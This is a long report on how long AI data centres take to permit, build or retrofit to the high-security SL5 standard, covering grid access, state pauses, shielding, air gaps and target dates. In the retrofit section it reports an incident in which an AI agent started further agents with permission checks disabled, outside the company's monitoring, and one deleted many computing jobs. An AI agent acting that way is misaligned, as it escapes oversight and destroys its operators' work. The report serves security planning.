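Interim service could let a data centre connect sooner, before the grid upgrades are complete, if it agrees to cut its power use when the grid is under strain. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer this to data centres next to power plants, as Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains. PJM now wants to start its new services on 16 March 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), customers would have to cut their use within five minutes of an instruction and would lose the service if they failed to do so a second time.

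The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has a similar service that can last up to seven years. An AI company could use such a connection by pausing a training run or switching to its own generators. This would suit a training site better than one that has to serve customers at all hours.

### State and local pauses

Conditions in a favourable location can change quickly, as they did in Texas. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving power for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

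The permit pause lasted eight weeks and ended in mid-November. Soon afterwards, the regulator issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause appears to have continued. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT must report its findings by 10 December, and the state utility commission plans to discuss them on 17 December.

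Texas could still restrict data centres after a favourable report. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a moratorium on data centres, and that legislators have filed bills to restrict them. The Carnegie report's 24-month estimate may therefore be too short, because it assumes a favourable state such as Texas and dates from two months before the first pause.

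Local opposition is also widespread. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction. Some pauses stop new zoning applications, and others block water or sewer service. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes a utility authority that refused both services to data centres at the request of the towns it serves.

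So far these pauses have delayed few projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked them against the records of thousands of projects and found that local bans and New York's statewide pause were likely to delay about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the 38 gigawatts it expects to open in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, 2026). The delay estimate leaves out the Texas permit pause.

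Most pauses stop new applications but do not cancel existing approvals. Some are very short. Oakland adopted a 45-day pause in October, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. Others do not cover the land that developers want. Brownsville, Texas, removed the land under SpaceX's site from its city limits, so the city's moratorium does not apply there.

These results are less reassuring for a future security mandate because SemiAnalysis looked mainly at sites that already had permits or had started construction. A company that responded to a new law by looking for new land would be at an earlier stage, which the pauses do affect. In Pennsylvania, for example, a township adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint had filed for its special permission, and the local decision slipped to the following year.

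### Faster and slower countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, for ten countries, how long a representative AI data centre takes to start operating. They averaged the times for projects that wait for grid power and projects that begin with on-site power.

| Country | Months from project approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
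| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The count runs from when a project has its main permits and a confirmed plan for power to when its first chips are working. It leaves out the site search, permitting, and roughly another year to reach full capacity. If permits took 12 months, a US site would need about 36 months from its first application to its first working chips, and about 48 months to reach full capacity.

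The United Arab Emirates is fast because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. The estimate for the country predates the recent war with Iran, in which drones struck two Amazon data centres there. The Carnegie report assumes that even a short war would add six months. Germany has one of Europe's most congested grids, and a connection there can take up to seven years. The British government hopes its "AI Growth Zones", where projects get faster planning and grid approval, will cut connection times by up to five years.

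Permits also take much less time in China than in the United States. According to Anthropic, construction permits there typically take three to six months, because national leaders can push local officials to clear priority projects. If an international agreement gave every country the same deadline for opening compliant sites, some countries would therefore find it much easier to meet than others. Germany might need to start almost two years earlier than the United Arab Emirates.

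### How a security mandate changes the choice of site

Developers now choose sites mainly for power and speed. A security mandate would add other conditions, starting with space. A wide strip of empty land around the building, known as stand-off distance, gives guards time to react to an intruder and weakens any radio emissions before they reach the fence. If a rule required 100 metres of clear land on every side of a building measuring 200 by 100 metres, the plot would have to measure 400 by 300 metres, six times the area of the building.

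The extra land would cost little compared with the chips, but a large plot near a strong power line is hard to find. Shielding in the walls could replace some of the distance, though it would require more construction work.

The need for separation from other tenants would also limit the choice of sites. Many companies rent halls in buildings where other customers' staff come and go and the landlord controls the cooling and power. A highly secure data centre would probably need the whole building, or a part with its own entrance and utilities. That makes it harder to save time by renting space that already has permits and electricity.

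The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review foreign investments in a data centre and some property deals near listed military sites or ports. By law it has 45 days for a first review and usually another 45 if it opens an investigation. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to check the location and the investors during planning and to allow time for a complex review. A company that files early can go through the review while it applies for its other permits. An entirely US-owned project would normally not need a CFIUS review.

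Restrictions on equipment could cause longer delays than the CFIUS review. Many critical transformer parts come from China, and Anthropic says people have periodically found hidden access routes, or "backdoors", in Chinese energy components. A mandate might exclude Chinese suppliers, but Anthropic estimated the wait for transformers and circuit breakers from US makers at about three years. A company that had already ordered its transformers when the rule appeared might have to reorder and wait again.

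Secrecy about the location could also conflict with the permit process. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 data centre projects to let it publish details such as GPS coordinates, and only six had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT. ERCOT thinks concern about exact locations may be part of the reason, and will publish only the county. A security agency might also want exact locations kept private, but a mandate that covered compute verification as well would have to give inspectors the address, even if it were kept from the public.

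Federal land could solve several of these problems. Some Defense and Energy Department sites already have guards, wide boundaries and neighbours with security clearances, and local zoning would not delay construction. But only a limited number of these sites have enough power, and other companies would want them too.

A mandate would probably add only a few months to permitting at a given site. The bigger risk is that it rules out the sites developers would otherwise have picked. US projects are fast largely because developers can move to a friendly state with spare power. Without that freedom, a company could wait seven years for electricity instead of two.

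## How long does construction take, and what does high security add?

A developer can start building once it has land, permits and a source of power. On the three fastest gigawatt-scale projects in the United States, the first buildings were running 8 to 16 months after land clearing began, and each site reached a gigawatt after 16 to 29 months. Those sites did not have to meet anything like SL5. A company that designed for SL5 from the start would probably need another 6 to 18 months for its first building. That range is a judgement, because nobody has yet built a gigawatt site to such a standard.

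### How quickly companies have reached a gigawatt

Epoch AI follows the construction of large US sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements. It records when work visibly begins on the land, when the first building starts operating and when the whole site can draw one gigawatt. The date when the first building starts operating is often an estimate. Epoch AI assumes that this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, the usual time for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until there is evidence of that equipment.

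In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. That range relied on forecasts because no AI site had reached a gigawatt yet, though three now have. The table draws on Epoch AI's profiles of six sites, and its megawatt figures are for IT power, the electricity that the computers can draw. Total power, which also includes cooling and other overheads, is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

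| Site | Land clearing began | Months to first capacity | Months to 1 GW of total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2025 | 8 (239 MW) | 16 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | 16 (398 MW) | 25 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | May 2024 | 16 (103 MW) | 29 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | April 2023 | 30 (321 MW) | Not reached |
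| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | 33 (369 MW) | At least 43 (projected) |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | April 2022 | 42 (76 MW) | At least 57 (projected) |

On these estimates, all five sites that Epoch AI had expected to pass a gigawatt in 2026 fell behind. xAI had projected 12 months for Colossus 2, which took about 16. New Carlisle was two months later than Epoch AI had forecast, and Abilene was four months later. Fairwater Atlanta was always a borderline case, and Prometheus will probably pass a gigawatt in 2027. A government that based its deadline on a company's announced schedule would therefore probably set it a few months too early.

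Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus were slow for different reasons. One building at Fairwater Atlanta looked ready before October 2025, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* counts it as operational only from that month because the design pairs it with a second building. Meta began clearing land for Prometheus in 2022 and later changed its plans. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the result as a patchwork of tents, rented halls and ordinary buildings.

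Newer projects are larger and don't seem to be built much faster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists five sites of 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts where construction began between mid-2025 and early 2026. It projects that all five will be complete at the end of 2028, about three years after work began. Meta cleared the first land for its next flagship site in December 2024, and Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still shows no operating capacity there.

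Some of these durations depend heavily on which start date is used. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts from the first land clearing, seven months earlier, and gives 16 months for the same seven buildings. Microsoft (2026) says its Wisconsin building took two years and finished ahead of schedule, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates land clearing to ten months before Microsoft announced the project in May 2024.

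Sources also use different end dates. For Abilene, the Carnegie report's 13 months end around when Oracle began delivering racks, while Epoch AI's 16 months run until the first building was fully operational.

About 80 per cent of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site may have reached one gigawatt some months before or after the date in the table. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. This excludes projects that stall early, so the typical build looks faster than it is.

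### What made the fastest sites fast

xAI started with an existing building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it began clearing the land next door in February 2025 and had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors running by October. It put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. The company's earlier site, Colossus 1, reportedly took only 122 days to build, after xAI had heard that it would take two years, as Epoch AI notes.

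Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, enough for its first two buildings. The developer, Crusoe, built eight buildings to the same 103-megawatt design. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the third and fourth buildings took about as long as the first, 16 months, but work on them overlapped. Amazon also used many similar buildings at New Carlisle, and cooled them directly with air, so it didn't need the usual outdoor cooling equipment.

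Meta went furthest to build quickly. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* recounts how Mark Zuckerberg dropped designs the company had refined over a decade and told his team to put tens of thousands of chips in tents. In one part of Meta's Prometheus site, a tent had a roof less than five months after land clearing began. But the first tents there could not start operating until their gas power plant was ready, around the end of November 2026, about 18 months after land clearing. Abilene's permanent buildings took 16 months, so Meta might have lost little time by putting up permanent buildings in that part of the site instead.

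An owner could add some security features without delaying the opening if power arrives last, as it did there. But if power is ready early, any extra construction work delays the first chips.

### What the draft SL5 standard asks of a building

The most detailed public guide to an SL5 building is version 0.1 of the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, from March 2026. It takes most of its building requirements from ICD 705, the directive for secure rooms. Equipment that holds protected models or can reach them over a network has to be in a "Red Zone" built to that directive. This applies to offices as well as data centres, so a researcher in San Francisco would need to sit in a Red Zone to connect to the network.

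The draft does not settle how much of ICD 705 should apply. An owner who only wants to prevent theft of weights and encryption keys could follow less of it than one who also wants to prevent sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues also think SL5 may need an updated version of the directive, with additions for AI data centres. An architect can start from the draft today but might have to change the plans later.

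The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone have to form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and every opening for pipes, air ducts or power cables has to preserve the barrier. A hall full of 100-kilowatt racks needs far more of these openings than an ordinary secure meeting room, because coolant and electricity have to reach every rack. Engineers would therefore have to finish the cooling and electrical designs before work on the shell begins, whereas a developer in a hurry might normally start the shell while engineers are still designing the interior. Meta's tents would fail the barrier requirement, and Amazon's air-cooled buildings would need large openings that let air through but keep sound and radio signals in.

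TEMPEST measures stop the equipment inside from leaking information. Shielding around the Red Zone blocks radio signals, and dedicated power conditioning prevents a spy from learning what the computers are doing by analysing the power line. All equipment has to use wired connections. The draft calls for including these measures in the original construction as far as practicable, since shielding has to cover the whole enclosure.

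Power conditioning may be the harder part at this scale, because each building at Abilene supplies more than 100 megawatts to its computers. An owner who needs custom equipment may have to order it before construction starts. The law firm Crowell & Moring already describes projects that try to fit equipment with lead times of 24 to 30 months into an 18-month construction schedule.

The racks that process the most sensitive models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion in power) across a wide range of frequencies. This layer protects the models if the outer shielding fails, and it separates the racks from other equipment in the building. Abilene has about 50,000 AI chips in each of its eight buildings. At 72 chips per rack, a site of that size would need about 5,600 shielded enclosures if every rack ran protected models.

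Each enclosure would have to let coolant, power and data cables through without letting signals out. The owner would need to choose a design before fixing the floor layout and ordering the racks. The enclosures could add many months if manufacturers have to develop a version for liquid-cooled AI racks, or very few if a suitable product is available and they can deliver it during construction.

Secure entrances should add almost no time to construction. Every way in or out of a Red Zone needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors, identity checks and sensors that detect someone slipping in behind an authorised person. The architect has to leave space for these vestibules, but contractors can install the doors while others fit out the interior.

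Alarm response times have more influence on the site's layout. ICD 705 requires a response within 5 minutes where classified material is in open storage, or 15 minutes where staff lock it in approved containers. Running servers would probably count as open storage, so a large campus might need several guard posts. The developer should decide where to put the guard posts, outer fences and controlled areas when it plans the site.

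Data cables that carry traffic from the most sensitive area out of the Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduits, so that nobody can tap them unnoticed. The draft requires this even for encrypted traffic, which is stricter than the usual government rule. A campus with many buildings, like New Carlisle, could need a lot of conduit. Contractors can lay it while the ground is open for power and water lines, which adds little time if the routes are in the original plans. Otherwise, crews may have to dig up finished roads and work around live cables.

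The last requirement is an air gap, which means the whole SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Inside that network, the draft places the model weights in a smaller isolated area called a Weight Enclave, where hardware limits how fast data can leave. If the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, even a thief who controlled the entire link would need about 231 days to copy out a 2-terabyte model.

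The air gap requires little construction, but it affects the floor plan. Incoming data must be held in a physically separate area until the owner has screened it for attacks, and all the computers in an enclave must be in one facility. The owner should therefore decide early what the site is for. Training a model requires large amounts of incoming data, while serving customers requires sending out a constant stream of answers, which would use up the capped link.

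The rule could also mean that a company needs a larger site. Any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media such as disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They are also unsure whether long-distance network links can be safe enough, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers at each end. A company planning to split training across three sites might then need one site with three times the power of each. Finding that much electricity in one place could take years longer, a far bigger delay than any of the building work would cause.

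### Builders and materials

Secure construction also depends on who does the work, because a builder could hide a listening device in a wall or leave a gap in the shielding. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Nearly 10,000 people worked on Microsoft's first building in Wisconsin over two years, and about 550 full-time employees now work there. If a mandate required background checks for all the builders as well as the permanent staff, Microsoft would have to vet about 19 times as many people at the Wisconsin site as it would for the permanent staff alone.

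A government could limit the checks to people who work on the Red Zone. If one builder in five worked there, a project like Microsoft's would still need about 2,000 vetted workers. The contractor could begin vetting them while waiting for permits, but it would have trouble replacing anyone who left, and secure projects under way at the same time would compete for the same people.

Opening a site in stages would be harder too, because the draft requires a constant escort inside a Red Zone for anyone without the highest clearance. At Abilene and New Carlisle, the owners ran chips in finished buildings while thousands of builders worked next door. A secure campus could do the same if each building were its own fenced Red Zone. If several buildings shared one Red Zone, the owner would have to finish them all before using any, or escort the builders.

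Materials and equipment also need checks. Under the draft, owners should inspect critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and pass the security requirements down to subcontractors. Inspectors can do much of the inspection at the factory or in a warehouse, but a rejected part could still delay the project if its replacement takes two years to arrive.

Prefabricated buildings would normally save time, but the standard versions would not meet the security requirements. According to Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center*, a vendor's guide to bringing such buildings up to ICD 705, the work affects nearly every aspect of the structure, including walls, soundproofing and radio shielding. Armag has a commercial interest in emphasising the difficulty. Prefabrication might still save time if a factory included these features in its standard design,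 because workers could test each module before delivery.

### How much time high security might add

High security could add only a modest amount of time to construction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that would only run trained models, and says companies can build them today with proven technologies. That is much more optimistic than RAND's 2024 verdict on SL5. But a site for running models can be smaller and has simpler needs than one for training them, so the proposal doesn't show that a gigawatt training campus would be just as feasible.

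The figures below are rough judgements for the first building on a new site. They apply if the rule is final before design starts, vetted builders are available, and power and chips arrive on time.

| Stage | Extra months | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design before breaking ground | 2 to 4 | Whether the company can adapt an existing secure design |
| Enclosure and shielding | 2 to 6 | Number of openings and the contractors' experience |
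| Fitting out, including shielded racks | 1 to 6 | Whether suitable racks and power equipment already exist |
| Testing and repairs | 1 to 2 | How many leaks the tests find |
| Total | 6 to 18 | |

The first buildings at Abilene and New Carlisle took 16 months, so a secure equivalent might take 22 to 34. The two sites took 25 to 29 months to reach a gigawatt. If later buildings went up as quickly as they did there, a secure gigawatt campus would take about 31 to 47 months from land clearing. Colossus 2 is a poor baseline because xAI reused a building, and a company can't count on finding an empty one whose walls, floor and ceiling meet ICD 705.

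The top of the range is less certain than the bottom. Much of the upper estimate comes from the shielded racks and power conditioning, and a manufacturer that solved those problems in advance could cut several months from construction at every later site. But a failed shielding test late in the project could add more than two months if the fault lay behind installed pipes and racks.

In the invented schedule from earlier, permits and construction took 32 months. With high security, they would take 38 to 50. If the company applied for its grid connection on day one, the site would open after 56 to 68 months instead of 50, because construction was already the slower task. If all work waited for the rule, the site would open after 58 to 68 months instead of 58. Adding only six months of construction would not delay the opening in that case, because the building would still be ready before the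 grid connection.

A company could shorten the delay by paying architects to develop a secure design before any law passes. Design costs little compared with chips, and most of it would still be useful if the final rule differed slightly from the draft. Ordering thousands of shielded racks that early would be much riskier.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

Drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale. SL5 is mainly meant to prevent theft, and a building that protects secrets well can still be easy to destroy. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published the same month, includes the availability of models among its goals, but the attacks it lists are of other kinds, such as hacking, break-ins, insiders and tampered supplies, and none of its building requirements is meant to stop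 a drone.

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, argued at a congressional hearing in June that the cyber and physical resilience of data centres deserves as much attention as the debate over building them. WilmerHale cites the strikes as evidence that data centres are attractive targets in a war, and advises companies to consider regional stability before building abroad. The main US drafts do not yet require stronger roofs or air defences.

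Protection against air attack would be hard to combine with the rest of the design. Cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, so an attacker could shut down a site by destroying it, even if the building had a reinforced roof. Spreading computing across several distant sites might be a better defence, but the draft SL5 standard keeps each Weight Enclave in one facility. An owner could store encrypted copies of the weights elsewhere to preserve the model, though the chips would still be at risk.

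For sites in the United States, a government would probably leave air defence to the military rather than include it in a building standard. Air defence could matter more in the Gulf, and if a mandate there required reinforced buildings or buried equipment, the estimate of 6 to 18 extra months would be too low.

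## Can existing data centres be upgraded to high security, and how fast?

Nearly all of today's AI chips run in buildings that were not designed to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Owners can tighten software and access rules within days to a little over a year. They can add separate networks, fences and guards in roughly 3 to 18 months, mostly with the chips still running. Shielding a whole building to stop signals leaking out is much harder and could take 12 to 24 months, with its chips off for much of that time. Some buildings would never be suitable for shielding.

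### Where AI companies stand now

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 says the company protects its most capable models against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. The protection does not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or employees who can access the systems that process model weights. That puts the company between SL2 and SL3, since SL3 should stop insiders as well as cybercrime syndicates.

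The report lists ten main security measures, nearly all of them software or access rules. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and staff devices run only approved programs. State attackers were still out of scope in the next risk report, in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, Anthropic said that no frontier AI developer could yet stop state attackers. Anthropic also expects this to get harder as it adds computing power from several providers, some with weaker security than others.

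Google DeepMind updated its safety framework in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company now commits to "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. This level is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The commitment doesn't show what the company has already installed.

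OpenAI describes its security in more general terms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules, and the EU rules require only adequate cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists measures similar to Anthropic's, including access controls, hardened infrastructure and limits on outgoing data.

These documents roughly match an informal estimate that Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, gave in *Security*, a conference talk from May 2025. He put most leading companies between the end of SL2 and a solid SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies have probably improved since then, but none of the three publicly claims to have reached SL4. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists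 its industry-wide recommendations separately from the company's own roadmap.

### Which measures owners can add later

The draft SL5 standard doesn't give installation times for its measures. The times in this table are rough judgements for one large building that is already running, and they assume that vetted workers are available to the owner.

| Measure | Time to add | Do the chips have to stop? | Levels it helps to reach |
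|---|---|---|---|
| Software and access rules | Days for one rule, over a year for every system | Only for restarts | All |
| Separate network and a cap on outgoing data | 6 to 18 months | Hours to days, while crews move cables | SL4 and SL5 |
| Locks, fences, guards and secure entrances | 3 to 12 months | No | SL3 and above |
| Shielded racks | 9 to 24 months | Weeks for each row | SL5 |
| Shielding for the whole building | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 12 months | SL5 |
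| Replacement of untrusted equipment | Months for network switches, about 3 years for US-made transformers | Hours to weeks | SL4 and SL5 |

A company can change a single access rule quickly, as OpenAI did when it restricted its Astra model in August. Making changes across every system takes much longer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of making a long list of security improvements across the company. Anthropic was already working on these in May 2026 and aims to complete a strong majority of them by July 2027, which allows at least 14 months for the work.

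An incident at Anthropic shows why the last systems take so long to secure. According to rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start more agents with permission checks turned off, and the company's automated monitoring didn't cover these agents. Staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

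Separating the network is a bigger project. Crews can lay new cables and install new switches beside the old ones, so the chips only have to stop for the changeover. Changing how people work is harder. Under the draft SL5 standard, staff could no longer write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, and all code would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run.

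Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a very small-scale prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security, meant partly to measure how much productivity would suffer. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into general hardening. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

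By October, Anthropic had built the prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", though the project had not focused on matching physical security. This change of view within five months is encouraging for sites that only run models, but it gives little evidence about isolating a large training cluster.

Isolating a data centre from outside networks also stops it from serving customers over the internet, even though its chips still work. The owner would have to move any existing customers to another site, and the time this takes depends on spare capacity elsewhere.

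Fences, locks and guard posts are easier because most of the work happens away from the chips. But secure entrances need space, and *Upgrade or Retrofit?*, an article in the facility managers' journal FMJ, warns that new security systems don't always fit into older buildings. The owner may have to build an extra entrance hall or close some doors.

### When the chips have to come out

Installing shielded racks is the smaller of the two shielding jobs. Workers have to disconnect each rack's coolant lines and its power and data cables, put the computers in a shielded enclosure and reconnect everything. If the enclosures are wider than the old racks, fewer will fit in the hall.

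The time also depends on whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or could meet a weaker specification, a question Thiergart and colleagues leave open. If a weaker one is enough, manufacturers might be able to adapt existing products, which would bring the time closer to 9 months than 24.

Shielding a whole building usually requires emptying it. In a finished hall, the racks stand on the floor and pipes and cables run along the walls and ceiling, so workers can't reach the surfaces they have to seal. Armag, which sells secure modular buildings, says that workers often have to remove the existing walls entirely and that the site must go offline during the conversion. The owner may also have to pay for a search for hidden listening devices, because nobody knows exactly who built the place or with what materials. Even then, the site might not get accreditation. A large concrete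 hall may be easier to convert than a prefabricated module, but workers need access to the walls in both.

A technician can replace an untrusted network switch in hours. Replacing AI chips would be harder and very expensive, because the draft SL5 standard calls for chips that protect models even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell generation relies on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers don't design their commercial products to withstand physical attacks.

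An owner cannot add the missing hardware to a finished chip. If the accreditor required that hardware, the owner would have to replace every chip that handles protected models, at great expense. One possible workaround, mentioned in the draft, is to run only a small set of programs that engineers have checked for leaks. This needs no help from the chip maker, but it is more work for the AI company and would not stop someone from physically attacking the chip.

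### How much computing time a rebuild costs

An owner who can't close a whole site at once could rebuild it in stages. Suppose workers rebuild one tenth at a time, and each tenth is off for two months. The whole job takes 20 months, and the site runs at 90 per cent of its capacity throughout. The total loss equals two months of the full site's output.

That would come to nearly $400 million, based on the revenue of nearly $200 million a month that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for a 100-megawatt site. The effect on a training run would be modest if its speed depends only on the number of chips, with a 90-day run on the full site taking 100 days on nine-tenths of it.

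Rebuilding two tenths at once would halve the duration but double the capacity offline at any one time, so the total loss would stay the same. How long each tenth is offline matters more.

| Time each tenth is off | Duration, one tenth at a time | Duration, two tenths at a time | Total loss, in months of full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months | 10 months | 2 |
| 5 months | 50 months | 25 months | 5 |
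| 9 months | 90 months | 45 months | 9 |

Two months could be enough to install shielded racks and new cables, but probably not to build new walls and floors. Epoch AI allows 150 days, about five months, to fit out a new building once the roof is complete. A full conversion also involves removing the old equipment and building the enclosure, so nine months may be more realistic. An owner converting one tenth at a time would then need seven and a half years.

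Working faster requires more vetted builders and more shielding material at the same time. It can still be the better choice, because a half-finished site may not count as secure. If all ten parts share one outer barrier, that barrier gives no protection until the last part is ready.

The industry's growth also makes slow rebuilds less worthwhile. If a company's computing power doubled every nine months, it would have about 4.7 times as much after 20 months, and a site that held all of it at the start would hold only about a fifth. For most companies, putting new chips into secure buildings and using the old site for less sensitive work would be quicker than rebuilding.

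The most valuable thing about an old site may be its power supply. An owner with spare land could put up a secure building next to the old one, then move the racks across in batches, transferring the power as the old building empties. The new building might take 22 to 34 months, like any other secure building, but the chips would be off only during the move. If each batch were off for two weeks, the owner would lose about half a month of output instead of nine months. This would not work if the chips themselves fail the standard.

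An owner could also wait until the chips are due for replacement. The racks have to come out then anyway, so workers could shield the hall before the new ones arrive. That would save a lot of money, but a government with an urgent deadline might not want to wait several years.

### Which obstacles money can't remove

Thiergart and colleagues say the capabilities in their draft "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent". They mean capabilities with long lead times, such as secure buildings, hardware and the organisation to run them. They are probably right about these, but the reasons vary, and only some rule out a retrofit altogether.

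Most of the obstacles are cost and lost computing time. An owner willing to accept both can strip a building to its frame and put in new walls, racks and cables. Companies avoid this because it is expensive and takes chips offline while competitors keep all of theirs running. The web version of Nevo's proposal, published by the think tank IFP, argues that companies invest too little in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft. A mandate on all companies would remove the competitive disadvantage, but it would not shorten the work.

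Other obstacles come from the site or the building. An owner can't create a wide strip of empty land if the neighbours won't sell, and can't move other tenants out of a shared building before their leases end. In air-cooled buildings like Amazon's at New Carlisle, the owner would have to replace the cooling system and probably the servers, which amounts to building a new data centre inside the old shell. Upgrading sites like these may be impossible or take longer than building new ones.

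An upgrade also cannot recover secrets stolen before it, whether a spy copied the weights or hid a device in the building years ago. A new inner shield might block the hidden device, and the company could keep its next model in the upgraded site from the first day of training. A late upgrade therefore protects future models much better than existing ones.

Some security measures don't involve the building or the chips. Better access rules, guards and a limit on outgoing data could all be in place within about 18 months, and they would make theft harder even at a site that never reaches SL5. The *Holistic data center security guide* (2026), from the engineering consultancy IMEG, advises owners to plan security early, but existing sites are still worth improving.

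### Converting part of a campus

The draft SL5 standard allows ordinary areas in the same facility as a Red Zone, as long as those areas have no network path to the protected information. A company could therefore upgrade one building on a campus and keep using the others as before.

If the owner of the Abilene site converted one of its eight buildings and turned off the chips there for nine months, the campus would lose an eighth of its capacity during that time, or about 1.1 months of the whole campus's output. The converted building could be ready 12 to 24 months after design began, compared with 22 to 34 months for a new one. The converted building would already have power, and the owner probably wouldn't need new land permits.

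An even smaller area might be enough. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the machines that hold the weights need their own building, room or just racks, or how far a Red Zone must have its own power, cooling and fire protection. If a separate room with shared cooling were acceptable, an owner could probably finish one in about a year. Upgrading would lose much of its advantage over a new building if everything had to be separate.

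A converted building could hold a dangerous model and run it for a limited group of users, but the roughly 50,000 chips in a building like those at Abilene may be too few for the largest training runs. The company also couldn't link them to chips in neighbouring buildings, because that would open a network path between secure and ordinary areas.

Nevo would start smaller still, with government-funded pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. Engineers would use the pilots to test individual SL5 measures and train staff before anyone paid for a full-scale site. Nevo also wants US agencies to survey existing government and commercial facilities for ones that could be upgraded. This could save a lot of time. A few months of inspections would show which facilities have enough land, power and space, and owners could drop the others before paying for design.

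Some government facilities already run commercial models. Anthropic's February risk report lists versions of Claude for national security work that run on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from an accredited network. The strongest of these versions was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time. A cloud accredited for classified work isn't necessarily SL5, and these clouds may have few chips to spare. In an emergency, though, moving a model there might take weeks, and converting any existing data centre would take longer.

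### Target dates for SL5

Three published target dates for SL5 come from people who work on it directly. None comes with a schedule of tasks that would show whether the date is achievable.

| Source | Target | What it would mean in practice | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Option to use SL5 within three years | By May 2028 | Industry and government work together |
| Nevo, 2025 | National sprint of two to three years | 2027 to 2028 | The White House leads and government pays for much of it |
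| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Option to use SL5 by 2028 or 2029 | 13 to 36 months from now | Companies start the slow work now |

In the same talk, Thiergart said the work on infrastructure needed to happen in one to two years, meaning between May 2026 and May 2027. Thiergart based that figure on when AI might reach human level, possibly in under two years, not on how long the work takes, and thought the effort was already about three years late. Since then the task force has grown from around 40 people to a technical group of 100 and an executive group. Its latest possible date is also now 19 months later, having moved from May 2028 to the end of 2029.

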